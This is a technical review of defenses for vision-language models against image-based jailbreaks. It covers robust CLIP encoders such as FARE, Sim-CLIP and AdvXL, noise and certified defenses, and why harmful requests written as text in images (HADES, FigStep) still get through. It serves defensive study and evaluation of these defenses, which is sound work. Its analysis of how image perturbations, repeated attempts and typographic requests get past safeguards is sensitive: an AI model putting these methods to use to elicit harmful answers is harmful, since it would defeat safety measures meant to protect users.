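#### A check on the budget

One simple check needs no new experiment. Let A(ε) be the most damage that any image within budget ε can do. Every image within 16/255 of the original is also within 64/255, so

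A(16/255) ≤ A(64/255) ≤ A(128/255)

An ideal attack can never do worse with a larger budget. If the measured damage falls, the search has missed something.

Schlarmann and colleagues' jailbreak counts pass this check, since they rise or stay level at every step. Malik and colleagues' counts fail it on the undefended model, which uses the original CLIP. Toxic answers drop from 573 at 16/255 to 503 at 64/255, too large a change to be chance. The attacker could have reused the image from 16/255 and got 573 toxic answers again.

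The search may have got stuck, or the attack's goal may not match the test closely enough. The attack makes 66 hateful sentences more likely, which is not quite the same as making the model answer other prompts toxically, so an image can do better on the first and worse on the second. Either way, the counts are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, including against the robust encoders. With AdvXLCLIP-L the count is 272 at 64/255 and 271 at 128/255, although the larger budget is almost no limit. Starting from a plain mid-grey picture, it allows every possible image, including one with a written request. The count may be flat more because the search is limited than because the encoder is strong.

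In Hossain and Imteaj's test on the Llama-2 model, the larger budget made the image more effective against the original CLIP but not against either robust encoder. The image was presumably made for the original CLIP.

This check is harder because the main text of *Robust-LLaVA* mislabels the 64/255 counts (503 with CLIP and 299 with FARE⁴) as results for 128/255.

#### How adaptive the newer tests are

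Wang et al. (2025) and Malik et al. (2026) both ran attacks through the robust encoders themselves. This comes close to a fully adaptive attack on an adversarially trained encoder, because such an encoder has no detector or random step to work around. Malik et al. also attacked their best system with two methods other than APGD and got similar captioning and question-answering results, which makes it less likely that the system resists only one kind of search.

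For jailbreaks, both Malik's and Schlarmann's groups used the attack that Qi and colleagues had developed for undefended models. Neither group designed a new one to exploit the weaknesses that remain in a robust encoder. It is also unclear whether longer attacks would succeed. Hossain and Imteaj ran one of their attacks for 1,000 steps, and the search in *SLADE* still found nothing against TeCoA⁴ at that length. A convincing jailbreak test would try several objectives and extend the search until the number of successful jailbreaks stopped rising. Schlarmann and colleagues left stronger jailbreak attacks to later work.

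### Random noise as a cheaper defense

Malik and colleagues also tested a training-free defense that adds random noise to each image before passing it to an ordinary CLIP encoder. Under attack, this raised captioning and question-answering scores from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and it hardly lowered scores on clean images.

Noise disrupts an optimised perturbation because the perturbation has to be precise. It moves the vectors of a clean image only slightly, but it moves those of an attacked image much more and tends to bring them back towards the clean ones. With CLIP, adding noise raised the average cosine similarity between the attacked and clean versions from 0.53 to 0.71. With AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial instruction tuning, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so there was little left to correct.

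An attacker who knows about the noise can look for a perturbation δ that works on average:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[ L(x + δ + η) ]

where η is the random noise and E stands for the average over many draws of it. Malik and colleagues included such an attacker, who knew the range of the noise but not the exact values. Noise still helped considerably.

Even so, they do not claim that it would stop a fully adaptive white-box attacker, and they call it a practical black-box defense. This caution is justified because the encoder behind the noise is as fragile as before. The noise mainly makes the gradient harder to estimate, and an attacker can get a better estimate by averaging over more draws or running the search for longer. The defense is a form of gradient masking, as they openly acknowledge.

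A jailbreaking user can also submit the same image repeatedly and get different noise each time. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Limiting repeated requests would help, but it is a separate defense. Malik and colleagues tested noise only on captioning and question answering, so its effect on jailbreaks at large budgets is unknown.

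Changing the prompt is an even less demanding defense. Earlier work found that it helps to warn the model that the image may be perturbed, or even to put a random string before the question. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the stronger two-round attack and found only marginal gains with the original CLIP, but more useful gains on models that already had a robust encoder.

### Proof instead of a search

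A certified guarantee proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the result, however strong the attack's search is. The papers that introduced FARE, Sim-CLIP+ and ΔCLIP offer no such guarantee for a VLM, and neither do Malik and colleagues.

The best-known way to get one for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the most common label wins. If that label has probability at least p₁ and every other label at most p₂, no perturbation shorter than

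R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

can change the winner. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. R measures straight-line distance over all pixel values together, not the largest single change.

That difference makes the guarantee small in ℓ∞ terms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a strength of 0.5, and 99% of the noisy copies agree, then R is about 1.16. But a perturbation that moves all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 has a length of √150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1. The certificate would cover an ℓ∞ budget of only about 0.8/255, under noise strong enough to make most photographs unusable for an ordinary encoder. The proof also applies only to a choice between fixed labels, whereas a VLM writes free text, so a developer would first have to reduce its answers to labels such as "harmful" and "harmless".

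FARE's theorem limits how much similarity scores can change for a given shift in the encoder's output, but it doesn't bound the shift itself, so it isn't a certificate of robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues estimated the shift with 100 APGD steps at 4/255 on 500 ImageNet photographs. The average squared distance from the original clean vector was 903.8 for CLIP and 81.9 for FARE⁴, which correspond to distances of about 30 and 9. For a shift of 9, the theorem guarantees a change in similarity below 0.1 only if one of the two vectors is longer than 180. The estimate of 9 is based on the largest shifts found in 100 steps, and a longer search might find larger ones.

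## What robustness costs in accuracy

Most images that a VLM receives are ordinary, and a robust encoder usually makes its answers about them somewhat worse. There are two likely causes. Resisting small changes may itself require the encoder to discard fine detail, and brief training on a narrow dataset may make it lose some of what CLIP had learned. Better training data could fix the second problem but not the first.

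### Why resisting small changes discards detail

Suppose two images x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 2ε at every pixel value. Their average, m = (x₁ + x₂)/2, is then within ε of both. If no change within the budget moves the encoder's output by more than a distance d, then

‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖φ(x₁) − φ(m)‖ + ‖φ(m) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ 2d

So an encoder with a small d has to give the two images nearly the same vector, even if they show different things. This applies to images that differ by up to 8 of the 255 steps at ε = 4/255, and by up to 4 at ε = 2/255. Satellite photographs of two different crops, for example, might differ only by a faint texture of that strength.

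Real encoders are only partly robust, so they keep some of this detail. The argument also doesn't apply to strong features such as written words, so a robust encoder could in principle preserve them.

### The price of a larger training budget

The table compares the encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 2/255 and 4/255. It gives their average accuracy on 13 classification datasets other than ImageNet, and LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets.

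| Encoder | Classification, clean (%) | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attack at 2/255 | LLaVA, attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| FARE² | 67.0 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE⁴ | 61.1 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| TeCoA² | 60.0 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 54.2 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |

Replacing CLIP with FARE² lowers LLaVA's score on clean images by 5.1 points and raises its score under attack at 4/255 by 19.1. Moving from FARE² to FARE⁴ lowers the clean score by another 6.1 points and raises the score under attack by only 6.2.

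If a share p of all images is attacked, the expected score is

(1 − p) · (clean score) + p · (score under attack)

By this measure, FARE² beats CLIP only when attackers have perturbed more than 21% of the images, and FARE⁴ beats FARE² only above about 50%. Few services will see attacks at that rate, so average answer quality alone rarely justifies a robust encoder. A better reason to use one is that a single jailbreak or phishing link can do more harm than many slightly worse captions. The same reasoning favours FARE⁴, since exact-sentence attacks at 4/255 occasionally succeeded against FARE² but never against FARE⁴.

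### Which tasks lose most

The loss in classification accuracy varies widely by dataset. On STL-10, a set of common animals and vehicles, FARE⁴ reaches 96.0%, compared with 99.3% for CLIP. The drop is larger on EuroSAT's satellite images, from 62.6% to 18.3%, and on flower species, from 79.2% to 58.1%. Faint texture and colour probably matter in both of these tasks. EuroSAT alone accounts for almost half of FARE²'s average loss.

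Forgetting also lowers accuracy. On car models, CLIP scores 77.9%, FARE⁴ 63.8% and TeCoA⁴ 37.9%. TeCoA⁴ was trained on the same images with the same budget as FARE⁴ and is no more robust on this dataset, so robustness can't account for most of its loss. ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal this forgetting. TeCoA² scores 80.2% there, more than CLIP's 74.9%, because it was trained on the ImageNet labels.

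Inside LLaVA, the clean scores are as follows. SQA-I consists of science questions that come with a picture.

| Task | Original CLIP | FARE² | FARE⁴ | TeCoA⁴ | Loss with FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 109.9 | 102.4 | 88.3 | 11% |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 48.6 | 21% |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 68.3 | 63.2 | 8% |
| TextVQA | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 | 20.7 | 26% |
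| SQA-I | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 59.9 | 3% |

Schlarmann and colleagues conclude from the small loss in accuracy on SQA-I that FARE leaves LLaVA's reasoning intact. The loss could also be small because the language model can answer many of the questions from their text alone.

The 2026 comparison by Malik and colleagues covers more encoders, but its clean scores come from only 500 images per dataset, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues used all available images for theirs.

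| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO | Flickr30k | OKVQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 79.4 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 108.7 | 66.4 | 52.4 | 31.0 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 106.8 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 24.9 |
| AdvXL-H | 106.3 | 59.5 | 51.2 | 21.0 |
| AdvXL-G | 108.4 | 63.0 | 52.0 | 22.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 71.9 | 53.8 | 39.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 77.4 | 54.9 | 42.3 |

Robust encoders lose the most accuracy on tasks that require reading text in images. FARE⁴ lowers LLaVA's COCO score by 10% and its TextVQA score by 28%. AdvXL-G captions COCO as well as FARE⁴ does but lowers the TextVQA score by 47%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet seems to be the main cause, since AdvXL-H, which was fine-tuned on ImageNet, scores half as much on TextVQA as AdvXLCLIP-H, which was not. Both are robust, so robustness probably explains little of the loss. ImageNet classes rarely depend on written words, so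 an encoder can lose the ability to recognize text without doing worse in that training. TextVQA mostly tests small lettering in photographs, so a model that scores poorly on it could still read a request written in large letters.

### Missed objects and invented objects

POPE tests object hallucination by asking a VLM whether an object appears in a photograph. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of present objects that the model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. In Schlarmann and colleagues' test, LLaVA's average F1 fell from 84.5 with CLIP to 80.8 with FARE², 76.3 with FARE⁴ and 72.2 with TeCoA⁴. Malik and colleagues measured 86.4 with CLIP, 77.1 with FARE⁴, 74.3 with Sim-CLIP⁴, 82.4 with AdvXL-G and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L.

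Both groups treat a lower F1 as more hallucination, but a model can also lose points by missing objects that are there. Malik and colleagues published accuracy as well as F1 for several encoders, which is enough to separate the two errors. POPE asks about present and absent objects equally often. If a is the accuracy and F the F1 score, the share r of present objects that the model finds and the share h of absent objects that it wrongly reports are

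r = F · (1 − a) / (1 − F)

h = r + 1 − 2a

The table gives results for two of POPE's question sets. The first is about absent objects that are common in photographs, and the second is about absent objects that often appear alongside what is in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate. POPE calls the second set "adversarial", but its images are unperturbed.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Present objects found | Common absent objects reported | Associated absent objects reported |
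|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 80% | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| FARE⁴ | 66% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| AdvXL-G | 78% | 10.7% | 17.8% |

The two sets share their questions about present objects, and the calculation gives the same r for both to within 0.1 points, so the method seems sound.

With FARE⁴, LLaVA misses a third of the objects but invents no more than it does with CLIP. With AdvXL-G, it finds nearly as many objects as with CLIP but invents about twice as many as with CLIP. Malik and colleagues conclude from F1 that AdvXL-G controls hallucination much better than FARE⁴, but LLaVA invents more objects with AdvXL-G. Missing objects and inventing them are very different faults for a user who relies on a VLM to describe a scene, and F1 alone doesn't show which fault AdvXLCLIP-L has.

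### Fog and low contrast

Malik and colleagues also tested images with common kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The loss is (S₁ − S₅)/S₁, where S₁ is the COCO score at the mildest level and S₅ is the score at the most severe. This leaves out any loss that already occurs at the mildest level.

| Type of damage | Original CLIP | FARE⁴ | AdvXL-G | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% | 95% |
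| Fog | 14% | 84% | 57% | 61% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 25% | 23% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 28% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 2% | 3% |

Sim-CLIP⁴ behaves much like FARE⁴. The robust encoders tolerate JPEG compression better than CLIP does, perhaps because compression makes many small pixel changes, like those used in their training.

In the earlier *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues suggest that adversarial fine-tuning damaged CLIP's general abilities. That fits the results on snow and noise, where the web-scale encoders do much better than FARE⁴, but not those on low contrast, where AdvXLCLIP-L loses just as much even though it wasn't made by fine-tuning CLIP.

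An inherent limit of robustness would explain the contrast result. Lowering the contrast moves all pixel values closer together. Once every value is within 4 steps of the same grey, the image is within 4/255 of a blank one, and a fully robust encoder would have to treat it as blank. Fog has a similar but milder effect. If this explanation is right, more data will not solve the problem, though developers might reduce it by restoring the contrast before the image reaches the encoder.

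On VQAv2 the losses from low contrast are smaller, at 13% with CLIP, 31% with FARE⁴ and 37% with AdvXLCLIP-L. The language model can probably get many common answers right with little information from the image.

### Unusual photographs

Robust encoders also do badly on some unaltered photographs. ImageNet-A contains pictures that people recognise easily but ordinary classifiers get wrong. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CLIP classifies 70.8% of them correctly, FARE² 40.6%, FARE⁴ 23.7% and TeCoA⁴ 19.8%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, accuracy falls from 68.9% with CLIP to 43.9% with FARE⁴. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, replacing CLIP with FARE⁴ lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points.

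*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* reached a similar result in a 2026 audit of three OpenAI CLIP models and six robust ones, four of them FARE and two TeCoA. The robust models did worse than CLIP in most of the tests, including ImageNet-A, where they scored 34.2%, and photographs of objects with a false written label attached, where they scored 31.6%. CLIP itself scored only 38.3% on generated animal pictures made from odd prompts chosen to fool classifiers, such as one for green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day.

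The audit compares groups of models that may differ in size, and it uses a separate network instead of LLaVA to answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues compared encoders of the same size, so their results are better evidence that the fine-tuning itself reduces accuracy.

### Conflicting results for Sim-CLIP

Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP+⁴ causes almost no loss of accuracy. In LLaVA with Llama-2, the COCO score rises from 121.9 to 122.3 and OKVQA accuracy from 57.3% to 60.3%. With Vicuna, COCO drops from 118.9 to 115.3 and OKVQA rises from 54.3% to 55.7%. Malik and colleagues find that Sim-CLIP⁴ with Vicuna lowers COCO from 121.3 to 106.8 and OKVQA from 56.3% to 53.0%.

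Most of the differences in setup should have helped Sim-CLIP⁴ in the later test. Hossain and Imteaj put their encoder into a finished VLM, while Malik and colleagues retrained Sim-CLIP⁴ for larger images and may also have trained LLaVA to work with it. Both changes would normally reduce the accuracy loss, unless the original training settings work poorly for larger images. The two groups reported similar scores for CLIP, so differences in scoring are unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

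Malik and colleagues' *Robust-LLaVA* tuned the whole language model and reports COCO scores of 126.5 for CLIP and 117.3 for FARE⁴. The 2026 comparison used LoRA and reports lower scores for both. Yet the two papers report identical scores for Sim-CLIP⁴, to the second decimal, on all six datasets. Separate training runs would not produce that match, so at least one of the papers compares Sim-CLIP⁴ with encoders that had a different kind of tuning. Sim-CLIP⁴'s loss on COCO is 14.5 points against the 2026 paper's CLIP baseline and 19.7 against *Robust-LLaVA*'s.

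A substantial loss is still more plausible than none. FARE⁴ loses 11% on COCO in Schlarmann and colleagues' test even though it is trained to stay close to CLIP, and Sim-CLIP has no such constraint. Hossain and Imteaj also did not test reading text in images, where Malik and colleagues found by far the largest loss for Sim-CLIP⁴, 42%.

### Does web-scale training remove the cost?

Wang and colleagues say their approach brings robustness at "little-to-no cost" in clean performance. ΔCLIP scores 74.8% on ImageNet, close to the original CLIP's 76.6% at the same resolution, and it finds the right caption for a COCO photograph more often (68.4% against 58.0%). But it scores lower than CLIP on ImageNet-A (46.1% against 77.5%) and ObjectNet (63.3% against 71.7%).

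These differences don't isolate the effect of robustness, because ΔCLIP is also larger than CLIP. It was trained on partly rewritten captions, which may explain why it is better at matching captions to photographs. The choice of training data can also lower a score. OpenCLIP, which is the same size as the original CLIP but was trained on a different web collection, gets only 46.5% on ImageNet-A without any adversarial training.

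AdvXLCLIP-L is a fairer test because it is the same size as CLIP, and Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with it. On clean images, it lowers the average captioning score from 100.3 to 96.1 and question answering from 54.6% to 51.9%, a relative loss of 4 to 5%. FARE⁴ loses 13% and 11% in the same comparison. Adversarial instruction tuning lowers captioning further, to 92.1, and question answering to 49.4%, although it raises the POPE score slightly, from 83.4 to 84.8.

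AdvXLCLIP-H matches CLIP's captioning average of 100.0 but has about twice the parameters, and an ordinary encoder of that size would probably beat CLIP. Both AdvXLCLIP models were also trained on a larger and newer dataset than CLIP was, which may hide some of the accuracy lost to robust training. Measuring that loss properly would require training two encoders of the same size on the same data, one with perturbed images and one without, and building a LLaVA around each. Neither group reports this comparison.

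On everyday photographs, web-scale training probably removes more than half of the accuracy loss, and it preserves most of the model's reading ability. It helps little with low-contrast images, and it does not help developers who cannot retrain the VLM. If they use FARE⁴ as a plug-in replacement, they can expect to lose about a tenth of the COCO captioning score and a quarter of the TextVQA score.

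## Why readable instructions in an image pass through a robust encoder

A VLM with a robust encoder can still read text in images. This lets it translate a photographed menu, but it also lets a harmful request written in an image reach the language model much as it would without robust training. The attacker is not trying to fool the encoder, so training it against small perturbations does little to help.

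### Written words are a clean input

An image that shows a request in black letters on a white background has not been perturbed, so the encoder processes it as a clean image. FARE's loss compares the new encoder's output with the original CLIP's for every image within the perturbation budget, including the unchanged one. If CLIP's vector for this image contains the meaning of the words, a perfectly trained FARE encoder's vector would too.

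CLIP's vectors do contain information about words written in an image. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, found parts of CLIP that carry written words into the class token, the vector that FARE's loss compares, and switched them off to make encoders that ignore text. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured how strongly written words affect CLIP's classifications. They photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, then had CLIP choose between the object and the word. The encoder in LLaVA chose the object in 99.2% of the photographs when the writing was covered, but in only 33.9% when it was visible.

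FARE trains its encoder on ImageNet, where few classes depend on written words, so the encoder is not guaranteed to match CLIP on a page of text. Still, it seems to retain most of CLIP's ability to read, since LLaVA with FARE⁴ keeps about three quarters of its TextVQA score. The robust CLIP models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* also did badly on objects with a false written label. This suggests that written words still strongly influence their predictions, although some of the errors may come from generally poorer recognition.

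The argument is weaker for other training methods. TeCoA protects only the features that distinguish 1,000 class names, so it doesn't particularly favor preserving written words. Sim-CLIP trains the encoder to produce similar outputs for the clean and the perturbed image. Both contain the same words, so the encoder can satisfy this loss whether or not it encodes them. Training on web captions, as in ΔCLIP and AdvXLCLIP, directly rewards encoding written words, because captions often repeat words that appear in the picture.

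The perturbation budget doesn't stop written requests either. Turning a white pixel black changes its value by 255 steps, about 64 times the 4 steps that FARE⁴'s training allows. Every image within 4/255 of the written request therefore shows the same request, and the encoder is trained to give all these images nearly the same vector. This may help the attacker a little, because noise is less likely to garble the words.

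A much larger training budget would make the encoder ignore writing, but at an absurd price. A fully robust encoder gives nearly the same vector to images that differ by up to 2ε, so to treat black letters on white like a blank page, it would need

2ε ≥ 255/255, so ε ≥ 127.5/255

At that budget, every possible image can be changed into a plain mid-grey picture. A fully robust encoder would therefore have to give all images nearly the same vector, and the VLM could not tell them apart. At 4/255, full robustness would erase only letters that differ from their background by 8 steps or less (about 3% of the range), which most people would also have trouble reading.

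### The language model reads the request and answers it

A written request succeeds if the VLM reads it and does not refuse it. Let r be the share of written requests that the model reads correctly and q the share of those that it refuses. If a misread request never produces a harmful answer, the attack success rate is

S = r · (1 − q)

A robust encoder mainly affects r, while safety training is supposed to raise q. Suppose a VLM reads every request and refuses 40% of them, so the success rate S is 60%. If a new encoder garbles one request in ten, S falls to 54%, even though the model still refuses 40% of the requests it can read. Someone who looked only at S might wrongly conclude that the model had become more likely to refuse.

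Li and colleagues' tests suggest that q is the real problem. Some of the VLMs they tested often answered requests written in an image, although models reliably refuse such requests when a user types them.

The language model also strongly influences how a VLM responds to written words in general. All the LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested have the same CLIP encoder. On photographs with a misleading note, LLaVA identified the object in 58% of cases with a 13-billion-parameter language model and in 85% with a 34-billion-parameter one. In a small follow-up experiment, they replaced LLaVA's encoder with one less easily fooled by misleading words and kept the language model and training data the same. This brought no clear gain in robustness and lowered overall performance. A misleading note is not a harmful request, so these results show only that the encoder isn't the sole factor.

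*Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) instead attributes the success of written instructions to a misalignment in the visual embeddings, the vectors that represent the image. This fits what *Risk Awareness Injection* found about visual tokens, so the language model may fail to refuse partly because the request arrives in an unfamiliar form. Even so, FARE would not be a better defense, because an encoder that copies CLIP's vectors for clean images also copies the misalignment. The developer would still have to retrain the projection layer or the language model.

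### HADES against robust encoders

HADES is the main written-word attack that researchers have tested against robust encoders. It moves the harmful content of a typed instruction into an image that combines written words with a harmful picture. The full version also adds an optimised pixel perturbation.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues used a version without the perturbation. They used 600 harmful instructions in four categories and scored the answers with Beaver-7B, a model for judging harmfulness. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

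| Encoder in LLaVA | Animals | Financial | Privacy | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 44.0 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 | 62.4 |
| FARE⁴ | 33.7 | 52.4 | 65.3 | 72.3 | 55.9 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 31.9 | 52.4 | 66.1 | 72.7 | 55.8 |
| AdvXL-G | 30.2 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 65.1 | 48.1 |
| AdvXL-H | 27.6 | 38.1 | 51.1 | 64.9 | 45.4 |

About nine tenths of the successful attacks still work with FARE⁴, and almost three quarters still work with AdvXL-H. FARE⁴'s drop of 6.5 points is probably real, but it is only slightly larger than the margin of error, which is about 5.5 points if we count each of the 600 instructions once. The true margin may be somewhat smaller, because the percentages are all multiples of 1/900, which suggests that Malik and colleagues tried each instruction six times. AdvXL-H's drop of 17 points is clearly larger than chance would explain.

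These rates, like most of the perturbation tests, lack a clean-image baseline. If LLaVA would comply with none of the instructions when shown an ordinary photograph, FARE⁴ removes 10% of the attack's effect and AdvXL-H removes 27%. If it would comply with 30% of them whichever encoder it used, they remove 20% and 52%. Malik and colleagues say their models offer the strongest protection against HADES. That is true among the five systems in the table, but a VLM that still complies 45% of the time isn't well protected.

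Hossain and Imteaj tested the full version, with a perturbation optimised on MiniGPT-4. They used two categories of instruction and the same judge. They also included JailGuard, which keeps the original encoder.

| Defense | Vicuna, violence | Vicuna, toxic | Llama-2, violence | Llama-2, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 96.0 | 92.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 77.0 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
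| Sim-CLIP+⁴ | 72.3 | 74.0 | 64.1 | 73.3 |
| JailGuard | 71.3 | 73.1 | 65.0 | 61.0 |

The robust encoders lower the success rate more here, by almost 24 points for Sim-CLIP+⁴ on violence prompts with Vicuna. A drop this large needs an explanation if written requests pass through a robust encoder.

### Why the success rates fall

#### The perturbation

The simplest explanation for Hossain and Imteaj's result is that their images contain a perturbation, which robust encoders are trained to resist. The two papers together support this, since both report results on violence prompts for LLaVA with Vicuna, one without the perturbation and one with it.

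| Encoder | Words and picture | Words, picture and perturbation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8 |
| FARE⁴ | 72.3% | 77.0% | 4.7 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 72.7% | 72.3% | −0.4 |

With the original CLIP, images with a perturbation succeed 19 points more often than those without one. FARE⁴ removes most of that difference, and Sim-CLIP⁴ removes all of it. We would expect this if a robust encoder cancelled the perturbation but let the words and the picture through.

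JailGuard's results suggest the same explanation, since it also works best against attacks that depend on exact pixel values. JailGuard and the two robust encoders work very differently, but they all end up between 73% and 75% on the toxic prompts with Vicuna, possibly because they remove the same part of the attack. With Llama-2, however, JailGuard does much better than the encoders on toxic prompts.

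The comparison between the papers is rough because the two groups used different pictures, and Malik and colleagues may have retrained LLaVA around each encoder. A 19-point gain on another VLM is also a little surprising for a perturbation made on MiniGPT-4. ImgJP, also made on MiniGPT-4, succeeded in only 34% of cases by itself. Still, no other explanation fits the numbers as well.

#### Poorer reading and poorer vision

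The version of HADES used in *Robust-LLaVA* has no perturbation, so perturbation can't explain the drop. A robust encoder might instead read the words in the image less accurately. Hossain and Imteaj count an irrelevant answer as a failed attack, so a model that misreads the request also looks safer in their test.

But differences in reading ability don't match differences in attack success. According to Malik and colleagues, LLaVA scores 24.9% on TextVQA with Sim-CLIP⁴ and 25.1% with AdvXL-H, yet HADES succeeds ten points more often with Sim-CLIP⁴. LLaVA reads much better with FARE⁴ than with Sim-CLIP⁴, yet HADES has almost the same success rate with both. However, TextVQA mostly contains small lettering, and the encoders might differ less, or rank differently, on the larger words in an attack image.

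The encoder could also misperceive the harmful picture. Robust encoders have particular trouble with unusual photographs, and a picture from an image generator may well be unusual. With FARE⁴, the success rate falls by 23% of its original value on animal prompts but by only 6% on privacy and violence prompts. If illegible letters were the only problem, the drop should be more even. The attack may depend more on the picture for some subjects than for others, but nobody has tested the words and the picture separately.

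#### Retraining

Malik and colleagues had to train LLaVA around AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, so those systems have a different projection layer and a differently tuned language model. Wang and colleagues point out that instruction tuning can itself weaken a model's safety training. Two separately trained systems may therefore refuse at different rates even if their encoders convey the same information.

This could explain much of the gap between AdvXL-H and Sim-CLIP⁴, especially since the two systems may have had different kinds of tuning. Retraining cannot explain Hossain and Imteaj's results, because they put Sim-CLIP+⁴ into a finished VLM.

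The lower success rates are compatible with the argument about clean inputs but do not confirm it, because neither group tested written words alone.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The best encoder for a clean test is one that is robust and also lets the model read text well. AdvXLCLIP-H fits, since Malik and colleagues found that LLaVA scores almost the same on TextVQA with it as with CLIP. ΔCLIP would also work. Both are about twice the size of CLIP's encoder, so the fairest control would be an ordinary encoder of the same size as them.

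A researcher would train LLaVA around the robust encoder and around the control with the same data and settings, then give both systems the same harmful requests in four forms:

- as typed text with an ordinary photograph
- as writing on a plain background
- as typed text with the harmful picture
- as writing combined with the harmful picture

The researcher would also ask each system to copy out the text in the image. This measures r directly, and the refusal rate among correctly read requests is then q = 1 − S/r.

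If poor reading caused the drop in *Robust-LLaVA*, the drop should nearly disappear with an encoder that reads as well as CLIP. If the background picture caused it, writing on a plain background should succeed equally often in both systems. A difference that also appears with typed requests would point to retraining. If the robust system read the plain writing perfectly and complied with typed requests as often as the control, but still refused more requests written in images, the argument about clean inputs would be incomplete.

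Malik and colleagues already have the necessary models, but their 2026 jailbreak tests cover only white-box perturbations. Wang and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. *MMJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for separating the factors behind multimodal jailbreaks, may offer a convenient set of prompts.

### When a perturbation turns into writing

At large budgets, a pixel perturbation can begin to look like written text. Wang and colleagues published images that their search had optimised to make various models output a target sentence, an instruction to readers to sell their stocks. Parts of that sentence seem to be visible in the images for Δ²LLaVA at a budget of 16/255, although the search only changed pixel values to make the sentence more likely and had no instruction to draw letters.

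A gradient search makes the changes to an image that raise the probability of the target output fastest. With the original CLIP, these are patterns that mean nothing to a person, and there are so many of them that the search uses nothing else. Adversarial training makes the encoder insensitive to such patterns, but the encoder must still respond to meaningful content so that the VLM can describe pictures and read signs. The search then has to rely on changes that carry meaning, and when the target is a particular sentence, the most direct of these is to write that sentence in the image.

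The budget determines whether there is room for it. The search can brighten the letters by ε and darken the background by ε, so it can create a contrast of up to 2ε:

- at 4/255, up to 8 steps, or 3% of the range
- at 16/255, up to 32 steps, or 13% of the range

ΔCLIP's last training stage used a budget of 8/255, which pushes the encoder to ignore differences of up to 16 steps. Letters with a contrast of 8 steps fall within that range, but those with a contrast of 32 are well outside it. This fits the observation that the writing appears at 16/255.

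Wang and colleagues compare their finding with earlier work in which attacks on adversarially trained models also started to show meaningful content. But the evidence for text is still limited to a few example images for one target sentence, and nobody has measured how legible the letters are. Running a text-recognition program on a larger set of attacked images would be an easy way to do so. The "Sellwood sign" that LLaVA with FARE⁴ reported at 8/255 hints at the same effect, since the model may have detected lettering.

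If the effect is general, more robust encoders will push attackers towards instructions written in the image. An attack with a large perturbation budget would then succeed because the VLM correctly reads the text, and more adversarial training of the same kind would not fix that. Wang and colleagues suggest training LLaVA on images with written attacks, but they have not tried it. This could help if it taught the language model how to respond to such text.

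### FigStep and MM-SafetyBench

The most direct evidence would come from running robust encoders on the standard tests for written requests. *FigStep* (2023) introduced the best known of these, which puts the harmful instruction in the image as text. MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful questions with generated pictures, written words or both, so it would also help separate the effects of the words and the picture.

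No one seems to have published a result for a robust encoder on either test. The papers that introduced FARE, Sim-CLIP+ and ΔCLIP do not report one, and neither do Malik and colleagues. FigStep would be particularly informative because it has no harmful picture and no perturbation. If the argument about clean inputs is right, FARE⁴ should lower FigStep's success rate on LLaVA only by the share of requests that LLaVA can no longer read.

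A robust encoder would have plenty of room to lower FigStep's success rate. *Con Instruction* (2025) ran FigStep on five undefended VLMs, including two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and success rates ranged from about 36% to 90%, depending on the model and the scoring method.

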